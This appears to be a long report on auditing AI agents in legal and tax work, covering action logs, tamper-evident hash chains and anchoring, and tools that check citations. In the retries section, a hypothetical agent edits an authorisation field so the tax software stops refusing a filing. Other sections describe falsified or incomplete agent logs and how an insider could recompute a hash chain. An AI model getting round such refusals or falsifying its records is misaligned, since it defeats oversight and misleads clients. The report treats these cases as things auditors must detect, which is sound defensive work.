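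The draft has no clear place to record human approval. One optional field records that a person intervened in an action or overrode it, but a partner who approves a tax return unchanged has arguably done neither. A "decision" record can have the value "approve", but it describes a decision by the agent. In Sharif's example, an agent approves a £500 payment this way with no person involved. An auditor searching such a log for approvals could easily mistake the agent's approval for a human's.

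The `outcome` field can be misread in a similar way. In a record written before the action, "success" means only that the agent had permission to go ahead. Even in a record written afterwards, it might mean only that the firm sent the return, not that the IRS accepted it. The firm would need another record for the IRS's reply.

The draft also has no field for the client's matter. Its session number groups the records of one continuous run, but a tax return may take several runs over several weeks. A firm would probably have to add its own fields to `action_detail`, including the matter number and the approved draft.

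The draft is not a reliable source of legal advice. Its August 2026 version still gives that month as the start of the EU AI Act's logging duties, although the EU had already postponed them. It also applies the Act's minimum log fields for certain biometric systems to every high-risk system.

Saving storage space is a weak reason to leave fields out. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year, excluding the documents themselves.

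### Retries, refusals, approvals and hand-offs

As with the office agent's blocked email, a log that omits failed attempts can make a violation look like ordinary work.

An action log must include failed attempts and any changes the agent makes before trying again. Suppose the tax software refuses to transmit a return because the client has not signed the authorisation. The agent changes the field "authorisation received" from no to yes and tries again, and the return goes through. A log of only successful transmissions would show one ordinary filing. If the log also includes the refusal and the change, the auditor can see that the agent got round the rule. The same steps would be harmless if the client's signature had arrived between the two attempts, so the auditor also needs the record of the signature.

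Retries matter even when no rule applies. If the agent sends an invoice, receives no confirmation and sends it again, the customer may receive it twice. An auditor can explain the duplicate only if the log includes the attempt that seemed to fail.

A record of a refusal should give the reason and show that the software refused the action before it could take effect. The draft requires a refusal to be recorded before the action, and it lists nine standard reasons, such as insufficient permission or a repeated request. Software that checks actions in advance can write these records as it works.

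For each approval, the log must record who gave it, when, and the exact version they approved. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes recording whether the reviewer approved, modified or denied each high-impact action, which would let a firm track how often its reviewers overrule the agent. If a partner corrects a figure before approving a tax return, the firm should keep both versions. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether the agent or the partner introduced an error.

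Auditors most easily lose track of who is responsible when one agent hands work to another. In the example, the tax software transmitted the return for the filing agent, which acted for the preparer agent, which acted for the partner, making a chain of four links. Nian and colleagues count the links an auditor can recover, working back from the software and stopping at the first gap. If the log omits the preparer agent's request, the auditor recovers two of the four, even if the partner's original instruction is on file elsewhere.

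The log should also keep what one agent passed to the next. If the gathering agent misread the clinic's bill, that record would show where the mistake began. The draft's delegation record names the receiving agent but stores only a hash of the task description, so the auditor would also need the original description.

### What current records look like

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how well legal or tax agents log their work. The available evidence comes from open-source software, consumer credit and an older IRS chat service.

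Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) for known kinds of security flaw. The scanner, which reads code without running it, produced 617 findings and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. The paper argues that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

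It is reasonable to suspect that projects with security flaws also keep poor logs, but the scan did not test this, and either problem can occur without the other. The raw count of 617 findings may also be too high, since only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. In a test reported in *Agent Audit* (Zhang and Nian, 2026), the scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws in 22 samples and raised 6 false alarms. On OpenClaw, a large open-source assistant, a later version produced 680 findings, and automated sorting dismissed 615 of them as probable false alarms. Most of the 615 concerned privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose. The research group that built the scanner also wrote *Auditable Agents*, and it examined no commercial products.

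*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a group of agents that checked the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. The lender had to be able to give accurate reasons for each refusal, but none of the agent frameworks used could produce an adequate record of each decision without extra software. The frameworks' logs were good enough for debugging, but the entries for tool calls did not include the applicant's case number, so an auditor who started from a refused application could not find the searches and policy checks that led to the refusal.

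The team fixed this by requiring every tool call to include the case number, which let internal auditors reconstruct the calls for any case. But the existing tools had no place for the number, so the developers had to change and retest each one. They also found that the messages between agents were more useful as evidence than the individual calls to the language model, because each agent had made only part of the decision. A law or tax firm would save work by requiring, before it buys or builds tools, that every call include a matter number.

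The credit team's agents also kept applying an identity check to applicants with high credit scores after the lender had dropped it, because a reviewer had not yet released the new policy to them. Internal auditors noticed the error, which the monitoring software had missed. An agent doing tax work would make the same kind of mistake if it used the old 10% threshold for medical expenses, so the log should identify the version of every rule or source the agent relied on. Guda and colleagues also designed a check that runs before a decision becomes final and sends the case to a person if its record is incomplete. They acknowledge that a case can pass this check and still contain a wrong decision. Their account covers a single deployment, and the lender's audit records are confidential.

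The third piece of evidence is a log that had the right fields but unreliable entries. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined a chat service for people with unpaid taxes or missing returns. The service's chatbot gives preprogrammed answers, does not use generative AI, and can pass people to a human employee. According to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), performance reports showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed three. The likely cause was employees leaving finished chats open, which distorted the calculated length of each chat.

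Employees were also supposed to close every chat with one code recording how it ended. The reports for 2023 and 2024 contained 635,684 codes for 613,056 chats, because some employees chose several codes and others chose none. Managers knew the totals didn't match but had not investigated. In the reports, more than half of the chats appeared to go unresolved, but the IRS could not tell why because the system had nowhere to record the reason.

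These were mostly records of human work, so they aren't evidence of how well AI agents keep logs. But an agent's log could have the same faults, and software can prevent some of them by rejecting records with blank or duplicate entries. TIGTA could still establish some facts because the IRS had kept the chats themselves. TIGTA's auditors read transcripts for 40 employees and found that 24 had handled several chats at once. A firm that keeps only summary statistics about its agents could not make this kind of check.

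### When the log is missing

Logs go missing in ordinary work, such as when someone pastes an agent's text into an email or a report without the details of who produced it. The record is also sometimes split between several companies whose agents worked on the document.

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested *implicit execution tracing*, a way to identify the agents from the text alone. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then chooses one. In this method, each agent has a secret key that slightly raises some scores and lowers others, depending on the preceding tokens. The resulting pattern is too faint to notice in a sentence but becomes clearer over a longer passage.

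An auditor who holds all the keys measures how well each token fits each agent's pattern. If x_j(a) is the fit between token j and agent a, the score for a stretch of w tokens starting at position t is the average:

f(t, a) = (x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)) / w

The agent with the highest score for a stretch of text probably wrote it. The auditor moves along the text and marks a boundary where the highest score clearly shifts from one agent to another.

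In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that tried to identify the agents by reading the text got less than a third right. The method did not significantly change the agents' accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

Finding out which agent caused a mistake is much harder. The researchers took transcripts of failed tasks, removed the agents' names and applied three automated methods for identifying the agent at fault. Without tracing, these methods named the right agent at most 4% of the time. With tracing, they were right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, so a firm that relied on them would still blame the wrong agent about three times out of four.

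Even with complete transcripts that included the names, but without tracing, the same methods identified the right agent in only 35% to 54% of cases and the decisive step in 13% to 26%. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that a firm with a good log would still need a person to work out what went wrong.

Tracing must also be in place before the agents start work. Every agent must cooperate, and whoever runs the model must be able to alter its scores, which a firm that rents a model from a vendor often can't do. Heavy rewriting wears the pattern away, and the researchers did not test whether someone could forge or remove it deliberately. Tracing is especially poorly suited to tax returns because they consist mostly of numbers in boxes. An entry of $3,000 is too short to carry a pattern, and no one would want a key to influence the number the agent chose.

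Even perfect tracing would identify only who wrote the text. It couldn't recover a tool call, an approval or a policy check that left no evidence in the final document. If the tax firm lost its log, it could still get the client's email from its mail server, the filed return from the tax software and the acknowledgement from the IRS. But it would probably have to rely on the partner's memory of which draft she had approved.

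## Showing that a log has not been altered

The firm in the tax example keeps its own log, so in a dispute it would rely on evidence that its staff could have edited. Cryptography can expose such edits. The methods are decades old and cheap to run, but they protect only what was recorded, and a firm that controls every part of the system can still evade them.

### Building a hash chain

A hash function, H, computes a record's hash, or fingerprint. In a *hash chain*, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

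h_i = H(h_{i−1}, record_i)

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy function that works on dollar amounts is easier to follow. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the amount in the new record, divides the result by 997 and keeps the remainder (written "mod 997"). The first record has no previous fingerprint, so the function uses 0.

Suppose the agent read the clinic's bill for $12,000, received the client's reply that her insurer had repaid $1,500, and then forgot the repayment and claimed $4,500. The three records give these fingerprints:

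- h_1 = 12,000 mod 997 = 36
- h_2 = (7 × 36 + 1,500) mod 997 = 755
- h_3 = (7 × 755 + 4,500) mod 997 = 812

Someone at the firm later changes the second record to $0 to hide that the client mentioned the repayment. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 36 + 0 = 252 for that record, but the log has 755, so verification fails there. If the editor replaces 755 with 252, verification fails at the third record instead, because (7 × 252 + 4,500) mod 997 is 282 and the log has 812. If the editor also replaces 812 with 282, all the values match and the auditor doesn't detect the change.

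A chain therefore exposes an edit only if the editor can't recompute the later fingerprints, or if someone else kept a copy of the last fingerprint. An auditor who had written down 812 would notice that the last fingerprint is now 282.

With the toy function, changing $1,500 to $2,497 leaves every fingerprint the same, because the amounts differ by 997. Real hash functions are designed to avoid this flaw. For SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

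### Signatures, Merkle trees and outside copies

The logging software can add a *digital signature* to each record using a secret key, and anyone can check the signature using the matching public key. Someone who can edit the log file then can't recompute the chain unnoticed unless they also have access to the secret key, as an administrator might.

In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described a property they called *forward integrity*, which limits the damage if an intruder steals a logging key. The software regularly computes a new key from the old one, then erases the old one. Nobody can reverse the computation, so an intruder who breaks in at noon can't forge the morning's records. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and also prevents the intruder from reading earlier entries. Neither method protects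 entries the machine writes after the break-in.

These methods assume that the logger starts out honest. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, dropped that assumption and required the logger to keep proving its honesty to outside auditors. A hash chain makes such proofs long, so they used a *Merkle tree*. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the *root*, remains. To prove that record 3 belongs to a log of eight records, the firm gives the auditor the record and three hashes, which cover record 4, records 1–2 and records 5–8. The auditor computes a root from these and compares it with the log's root.

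The auditor does not see the other seven records, which is useful if they concern other clients. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's tree needed a 3-kilobyte proof, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. The tree can also prove that Tuesday's root covers all of Monday's records unchanged.

An auditor still needs a copy of the root that the firm can't replace. In *outside anchoring*, the firm regularly sends its latest hash or root to someone it doesn't control, such as an auditor, a timestamping service or a public log. The recipient learns nothing about the clients. Public logs of this kind already work on a large scale. One of them, Certificate Transparency, records billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, according to *Right to History* (2026).

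| Measure | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Editing, removing or reordering earlier records | Removal of the latest records, or a chain recomputed from the point of the edit |
| Digital signature | Forgery by someone without the key | Rewriting by someone with the key |
| Merkle tree | Any change to the records under a known root | A rebuilt tree, if nobody kept the old root |
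| Outside anchoring | Rewriting after publication, or showing different versions to different people | Anything done before publication |

If the firm anchors its log at midnight, anyone who controls the logging software and its keys has nearly eight hours to rewrite the record of a return that the agent transmitted at 4:10 p.m. Anchoring more often shortens that period. Somebody also has to compare the log with the published hashes. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

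Anchoring can have legal weight in the EU. According to *Mandato* (2026), which proposes a system of signed permissions for agents, a qualified timestamp or seal gives the anchored data a presumption of integrity under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services. The presumption doesn't cover whether the records were true.

### The four-level integrity scale

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on four levels:

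| Level | Protection | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries without detection. |
| 1 | Append-only | The system doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them. |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links that follow. |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can check entries without relying on the original system. |

The scale doesn't cover outside anchoring, so a firm that signs its log with its own key reaches the top level even though it could rewrite the log and sign it again. A buyer who hears that an agent has "signed, tamper-evident logs" should also ask who holds the key and who outside the firm receives the hashes.

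### What recent systems built and measured

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combined most of these methods in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their software chains an agent's actions, puts every 100 of them into a Merkle tree and publishes a hash derived from the root on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. They tested it by attacking a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten different positions.

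| Attack | Chain only | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last record, where no later record could reveal the change. Only anchoring caught the second version of the history, the attack that most resembles a firm rewriting its own log. There were no false alarms. These were single runs of attacks with predictable outcomes, so the percentages mostly confirm that the software works as designed.

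Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Roughly once every 100 events, the software also took about 30 milliseconds to prepare the hash for publication. The team found a similar pattern when it replayed 38 events from real coding agents. It estimated that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

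A tax firm probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and they accept that a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper when both sides have agreed on one. They think a blockchain is useful mainly in disputes between organisations that never chose a neutral party.

They don't report how long verification takes. The closest figures come from Crosby and Wallach, who measured how quickly their logger produced proofs on a 2009-era computer. The logger produced 8,600 a second for recent events held in memory, but only 32 a second for events scattered across the whole log. Even the slower rate would be more than enough for a dispute over one tax return.

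*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a hash-chained record of a model's history rather than an agent's individual actions. The open-source software logs training, testing and deployment, and lets managers record approvals and exceptions and the reasons for them. A verification function recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch. The tax firm could use such a record to show which model was running on 9 April and who had approved it.

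Ojewale and colleagues say integration takes modest effort, but they publish no measurements of overhead or verification time and no tests against attacks. Their design allows for signatures and outside timestamps, but the prototype relies only on the hash chain, so anyone who can overwrite its log file could recompute the hashes, like the editor in the toy example.

### False and missing records

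A hash chain proves only that nobody changed a record after the software wrote it. If the agent made up a client's answer and recorded that her insurer repaid nothing, that record will still pass the check.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a hash chain can verify a log that was false when it was written. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made the software write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

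Logs can be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the software refused them and recorded neither the calls nor the refusal. This fault, or a similar one involving invalid calls, affected 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests, but the logs still looked complete.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 logs. The model that best distinguished the altered logs from the originals flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10% respectively.

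Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that signing and chaining log entries can't show that every action was logged. For example, a firm might say that a partner approved every return its agent filed. The agent may have filed only two returns, both approved, or it may also have filed a third without approval and never logged it. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who has only the log can't confirm the firm's statement. Finding one unapproved filing would disprove the statement, provided the record of approvals is complete, but confirming it requires evidence that would have revealed any filing missing from the log.

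*Mandato* therefore goes too far in saying that its log lets an auditor verify completeness without trusting the operator. The auditor can verify that no record has disappeared since it was anchored, but not that the software recorded every action.

### Records the agent does not write

One remedy is to put logging outside the agent's control. In a draft submitted to the IETF, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, and the agent has no access to the key, so it cannot forge entries. But if the same firm runs both the platform and the agent, a client still has to trust the firm not to alter the log.

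Dai and colleagues placed a second logger between the agent's software and the model, and had it also record the processes the agent started and the files it changed. They then compared the two logs. An entry found only in the second log meant the agent's log had omitted something, and an entry found only in the agent's log meant somebody had added or changed it. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, although in 15 of them it found calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped. The second log exactly matched the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in these runs.

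A second logger can still record a false result if the result was changed before reaching it. In a further test, software changed a failed result to a pass before either the model or the agent's log received it, so the record of messages to the model was also false. The separate record of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. Similarly, in tax work, a faulty connection to the e-filing system might report a rejected return as accepted, and the firm would need the IRS's own reply to discover the error.

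Sequence numbers help auditors detect smaller gaps. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls agents' access to tools and numbers every record. Its verification reports a missing number separately from an altered record. If record 148 disappears between 147 and 149, the auditor knows to look for it. But an action that never reached the logger has no number, so it leaves no gap.

For actions that involve an outside party, the firm can compare its log with that party's records. If the log shows a filing that the IRS never acknowledged, the agent may have reported it falsely. If the IRS acknowledged a return that isn't in the log, someone filed it without logging it. The firm can use court dockets in the same way for litigation, and bank statements for payments. Financial auditors already make both checks, which they call tests of *occurrence* (whether each recorded event happened) and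 *completeness* (whether every event was recorded).

The auditor should get these records directly from the IRS, court or bank, because a copy that has passed through the agent's software may contain the same error as the log. The agent should also have its own accounts. In an example from Zhao, a mail server shows four emails and the agent's log shows only three, but the auditor can't tell who sent the fourth because the account is shared.

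Outside records are also incomplete. The IRS can confirm that a return arrived, but not whether the partner approved it, and it has no record of the agent's searches, calculations or discarded drafts. For those, the auditor depends on the firm's logger or the model provider's copies. Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind of matching on tax or legal agents. The coding tasks in *Hearsay* took seven minutes at most, while a tax return can take weeks.

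### Deleting client data from a permanent log

A firm may have to delete a client's data under confidentiality or privacy rules, but removing a record from a hash chain breaks it. The usual solution is to keep the data outside the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers each decision and a hash of the content, and the content is encrypted and stored elsewhere. When the retention period ends, the software erases the content, marks the record as redacted and adds an entry for the redaction, all without breaking the chain.

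Someone could still work out a Social Security number or another short value from the remaining hash. To prevent this, the firm can combine each value with a long random number before hashing it, and destroy the random number when it deletes the data.

Another method is to encrypt the content and later destroy the key, which also makes any encrypted backups unreadable. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives each event its own key, but computes it from a key shared by a batch of events, which is itself computed from a master secret. Deleting an event's key doesn't make the event unreadable as long as the firm can recompute that key. Destroying the shared key could make other clients' records unreadable too, so a tax firm would do better to generate a separate random key for each client.

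Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the General Data Protection Regulation. Compliance depends partly on whether someone can link the remaining entries to a person, which may be easy for an entry such as "client 3316, return transmitted".

Crosby and Wallach's method lets a firm delete whole records and prove that it deleted only what it was allowed to. Every record carries a label, and each branch of the Merkle tree carries a summary of the labels below it. A tax firm could label each record with the date its retention period ends, and each branch with the latest date among its records. Once that date had passed, the firm could delete the branch and keep only its hash and date, which would show an auditor that all the retention periods in that branch had ended. Before the deletion, auditors would have to finish any checks that depend on those records.

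With any of these methods, deletion limits what the firm can prove later. If the firm erases the clinic's bill and the client's email but keeps the chain, it can still show that the agent transmitted a return on 9 April, though not why the deduction was $3,000.

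## Checking sources and citations

Somebody has to compare section 213 with the agent's claim to see whether the section supports it. This takes several checks, and software is much better at the early ones than the later ones.

### Five checks on a citation

A US case citation contains several facts, and each can be wrong while the others are right. The citation *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993) means that the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of F.2d, a series of law reports. The 767 is the *pincite*, the exact page that is supposed to support the lawyer's point. The parentheses give the court and the year.

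| Check | How to settle it | Legal judgment needed |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Look it up in a database | Almost none |
| The quotation and pincite are accurate | Compare them with the text of the cited page | Little |
| The passage supports the claim | Read the passage and enough of what surrounds it | A lot |
| The authority is in force and applies here | Look up its later history, then read it | Some for the first part, a lot for the second |
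| The agent left out no contrary authority | Do more research | A lot, and the answer is never certain |

The first check, looking up each citation, takes little effort. CourtListener, a free database of court opinions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, has a tool that takes a citation and opens the case. A version for developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the database, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

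A failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is invented. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) looked up nearly 28,000 citations from appeal briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, and CourtListener lacked about 10% of them. Most of the missing ones used the private numbering of Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases. A hit in a general search doesn't prove that a case is real either, because judges quote invented citations when they reprimand the people who filed them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent these non-existent cases. To confirm that a case exists, a lookup therefore has to return the case itself, under the right name.

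Ordinary software can compare a quotation with the original, as long as it allows for brackets and omitted words. Checking a pincite requires a copy with page numbers, which free databases often lack.

A reader who knows the law has to judge whether a passage supports a claim. If the client's operation had been cosmetic, the agent could still have cited section 213 for the deduction. The citation would pass the first two checks, even though the section excludes most cosmetic surgery.

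Lawyers check whether a decision still stands with a *citator*, a service that tracks how later courts have treated it. The established citators require a paid subscription, and the Free Law Project is building a free one. A citator can show that a higher court reversed a decision, but a lawyer may have to work out whether the reversal affects the point at issue. The lawyer must also decide whether the authority binds the court hearing the case and fits the facts.

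Model Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to tell the court about directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side hasn't cited it. No lookup can show that such authority doesn't exist. Hicks describes tests by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A brief can have these faults even if every case it cites is real.

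### Real authorities, invented quotations

The cited authorities in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) were real, and the case shows how little checking that a source exists can prove. A few weeks earlier, the same federal appeals court had penalised the lawyers in *Whiting* for citing cases that did not exist.

Steven Howe was the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing his sentence for drug offences. A member of his staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, the AI system that comes with Westlaw, and CoCounsel produced a first draft of the brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. He prepared the reply brief in the same way.

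The judges became suspicious because the first brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources or anywhere else the judges looked. One, which was attributed to *United States v. Washington*, read "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient."

The brief also claimed that the court in *Washington* had reversed a sentence increase for playing a leading role in a crime, but the court had upheld it. The brief cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone. In fact, the defendant had conceded that he was a supervisor, and the court had ruled for him on a different point.

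All of these citations would have passed a database lookup. A text comparison would have caught the problems with the three quotations, but somebody had to read the two cases to discover that the brief misdescribed them.

The court ordered Howe to supply a Westlaw or LexisNexis copy of every authority. He also had to explain who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. Howe admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not verified the draft properly. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him and referred the matter for possible discipline. It also held that he should not have left non-lawyer staff to supervise the AI's work.

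*Farris* shows that a tool from a major legal publisher can contribute to a brief with false quotations, but not how often this happens. The opinion doesn't describe CoCounsel's logs, so a reader can't tell whether the tool retrieved the right cases and misreported them or never retrieved them.

### What counts of court cases leave out

Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in filings. At the end of 2025 it held an estimated 712 decisions from around the world, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A separate British tracker, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination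 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

The number of new cases per quarter seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. In June, Liu and colleagues wrote that the number of cases was growing steadily and that the problem was not correcting itself.

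The newer figures favour Charlotin, but they may not be final. If they cover his whole database, about 940 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. He had found only 712 by the end of 2025, so he would have added more than 200 older cases since then, and he may also add more cases to recent quarters.

The database counts only decisions in which a judge wrote about an error that somebody had noticed, so none of these numbers is an error rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many citations AI systems had produced for court filings and how many of those were wrong. If lawyers used AI for twice as many filings and the error rate halved, the count could stay the same. Judges are also much more likely to write about an invented case than about a pincite that is three pages off.

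The counts also can't show which kinds of lawyers or tools make the most mistakes. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, analysed a sample of 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the great majority of the firms were small or had only one lawyer. Lawyers at such firms may check less or have poorer databases, but small firms may also file more of the documents in which these errors come to light.

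Controlled tests come closer to measuring an error rate. Liu and colleagues asked eight successive default models of ChatGPT to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or had a different name. The earliest models invented around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The researchers based the prompts on filings that had contained invented citations, so ordinary requests might produce fewer. The later models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

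### Legal research tools in 2024

Most AI tools for legal research use *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Vendors claimed that this nearly eliminated *hallucination*, the tendency of language models to make things up.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim between March and May 2024. The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, to avoid suspicion that they had chosen questions the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts about cases. The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical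 Law AI, and scored the answers by hand.

*Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools* defines a hallucination as an answer that makes a false statement or cites a source that does not support what it says. An answer can therefore reach the right conclusion and still be a hallucination. The paper counts an answer with no citation for its main claims as incomplete rather than as a hallucination.

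Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions and Westlaw's tool on 33%. All three did better than GPT-4 did without a database. In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court held.

The vendors have since replaced these products, so the rates are historical. They were also calculated per answer, not per citation. A single error was enough to count the whole answer as a hallucination, and Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words.

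### Links and trust

LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet the same standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, whether or not the case was relevant.

In one test, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current law and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. That decision was real and no court had overturned it, so it would have passed a database lookup and a simple citator check. But the answer relied on how *Reynolds* described an earlier case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

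A link in an AI system's answer means only that the software attached a document, and it looks the same whether the passage supports the claim or contradicts it. Readers may still assume that the source has been read, as they usually can with a footnote in a colleague's memo. The link improves accuracy only if somebody checks the passage against the claim, and readers have less reason to do so when an answer looks well sourced. Magesh and colleagues consider citations that don't support the claim potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. This argument is based on how the tools work, as the team did not test how links affect users.

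### Using software to check citations

A second AI system might check the links that people don't open. Liu and colleagues built a test for such checkers. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI-written text was unlikely, and inserted five kinds of errors into half. They added 300 statements that language models had written about what a case had decided, most of them wrong. The checkers could search CourtListener and the web, and could take up to 30 steps for each excerpt.

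The table shows results on the 390 items the researchers set aside for testing. GPT-5 ran in software they had adapted for the task, while Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases caught | 100% | 94% |
| Mismatched names caught | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong pincites caught | 53% | 4% |
| Altered quotations caught | 95% | 72% |
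| Misstated content caught | 83% | 66% |
| All errors caught (*recall*) | 84% | 63% |
| Warnings that were correct (*precision*) | 41% | 76% |

Researchers often combine the last two rows into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Code had the best F1 score, 68.8% compared with 55.0% for GPT-5. A lawyer about to file a brief might still prefer GPT-5, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check and a missed error may lead to a sanction. But nearly six in ten of GPT-5's warnings were false, and a reviewer who sees that many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

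Some false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 66% of them as errors, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code about 11%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 from other sources and left 33 undecided. A checker should be able to return "not determined". Otherwise, when it can't find a case, it must either flag a citation that may be correct or approve one it hasn't verified.

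Length is another problem. GPT-5 used all 30 steps on nearly 30% of the items, often because it repeated failed searches. The typical excerpt contained two citations, but the longest brief the team collected had more than 1,000.

The checkers also found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had made, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. A firm could therefore use such a checker on human work too.

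Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on pincites to missing data. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Verma (2026) avoided this problem in *Is this Citation on Point?* by giving the models the text of the cited page, but the models still missed many errors.

Verma tested fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on roughly 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. When he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When the replacement was another case cited in the same opinion, they detected it 74% to 93% of the time. When he changed only the page number, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

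The models tended to accept a page that discussed the right subject. In one example, an opinion quoted a rule that courts must read statements in context, and Verma changed the pincite from page 364 to page 371, which described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and supported it with a quotation that was not on the page. It gave similar false assurance for about two-thirds of the errors it missed, so a lawyer who read its explanation instead of the page would have been more confident in a wrong citation.

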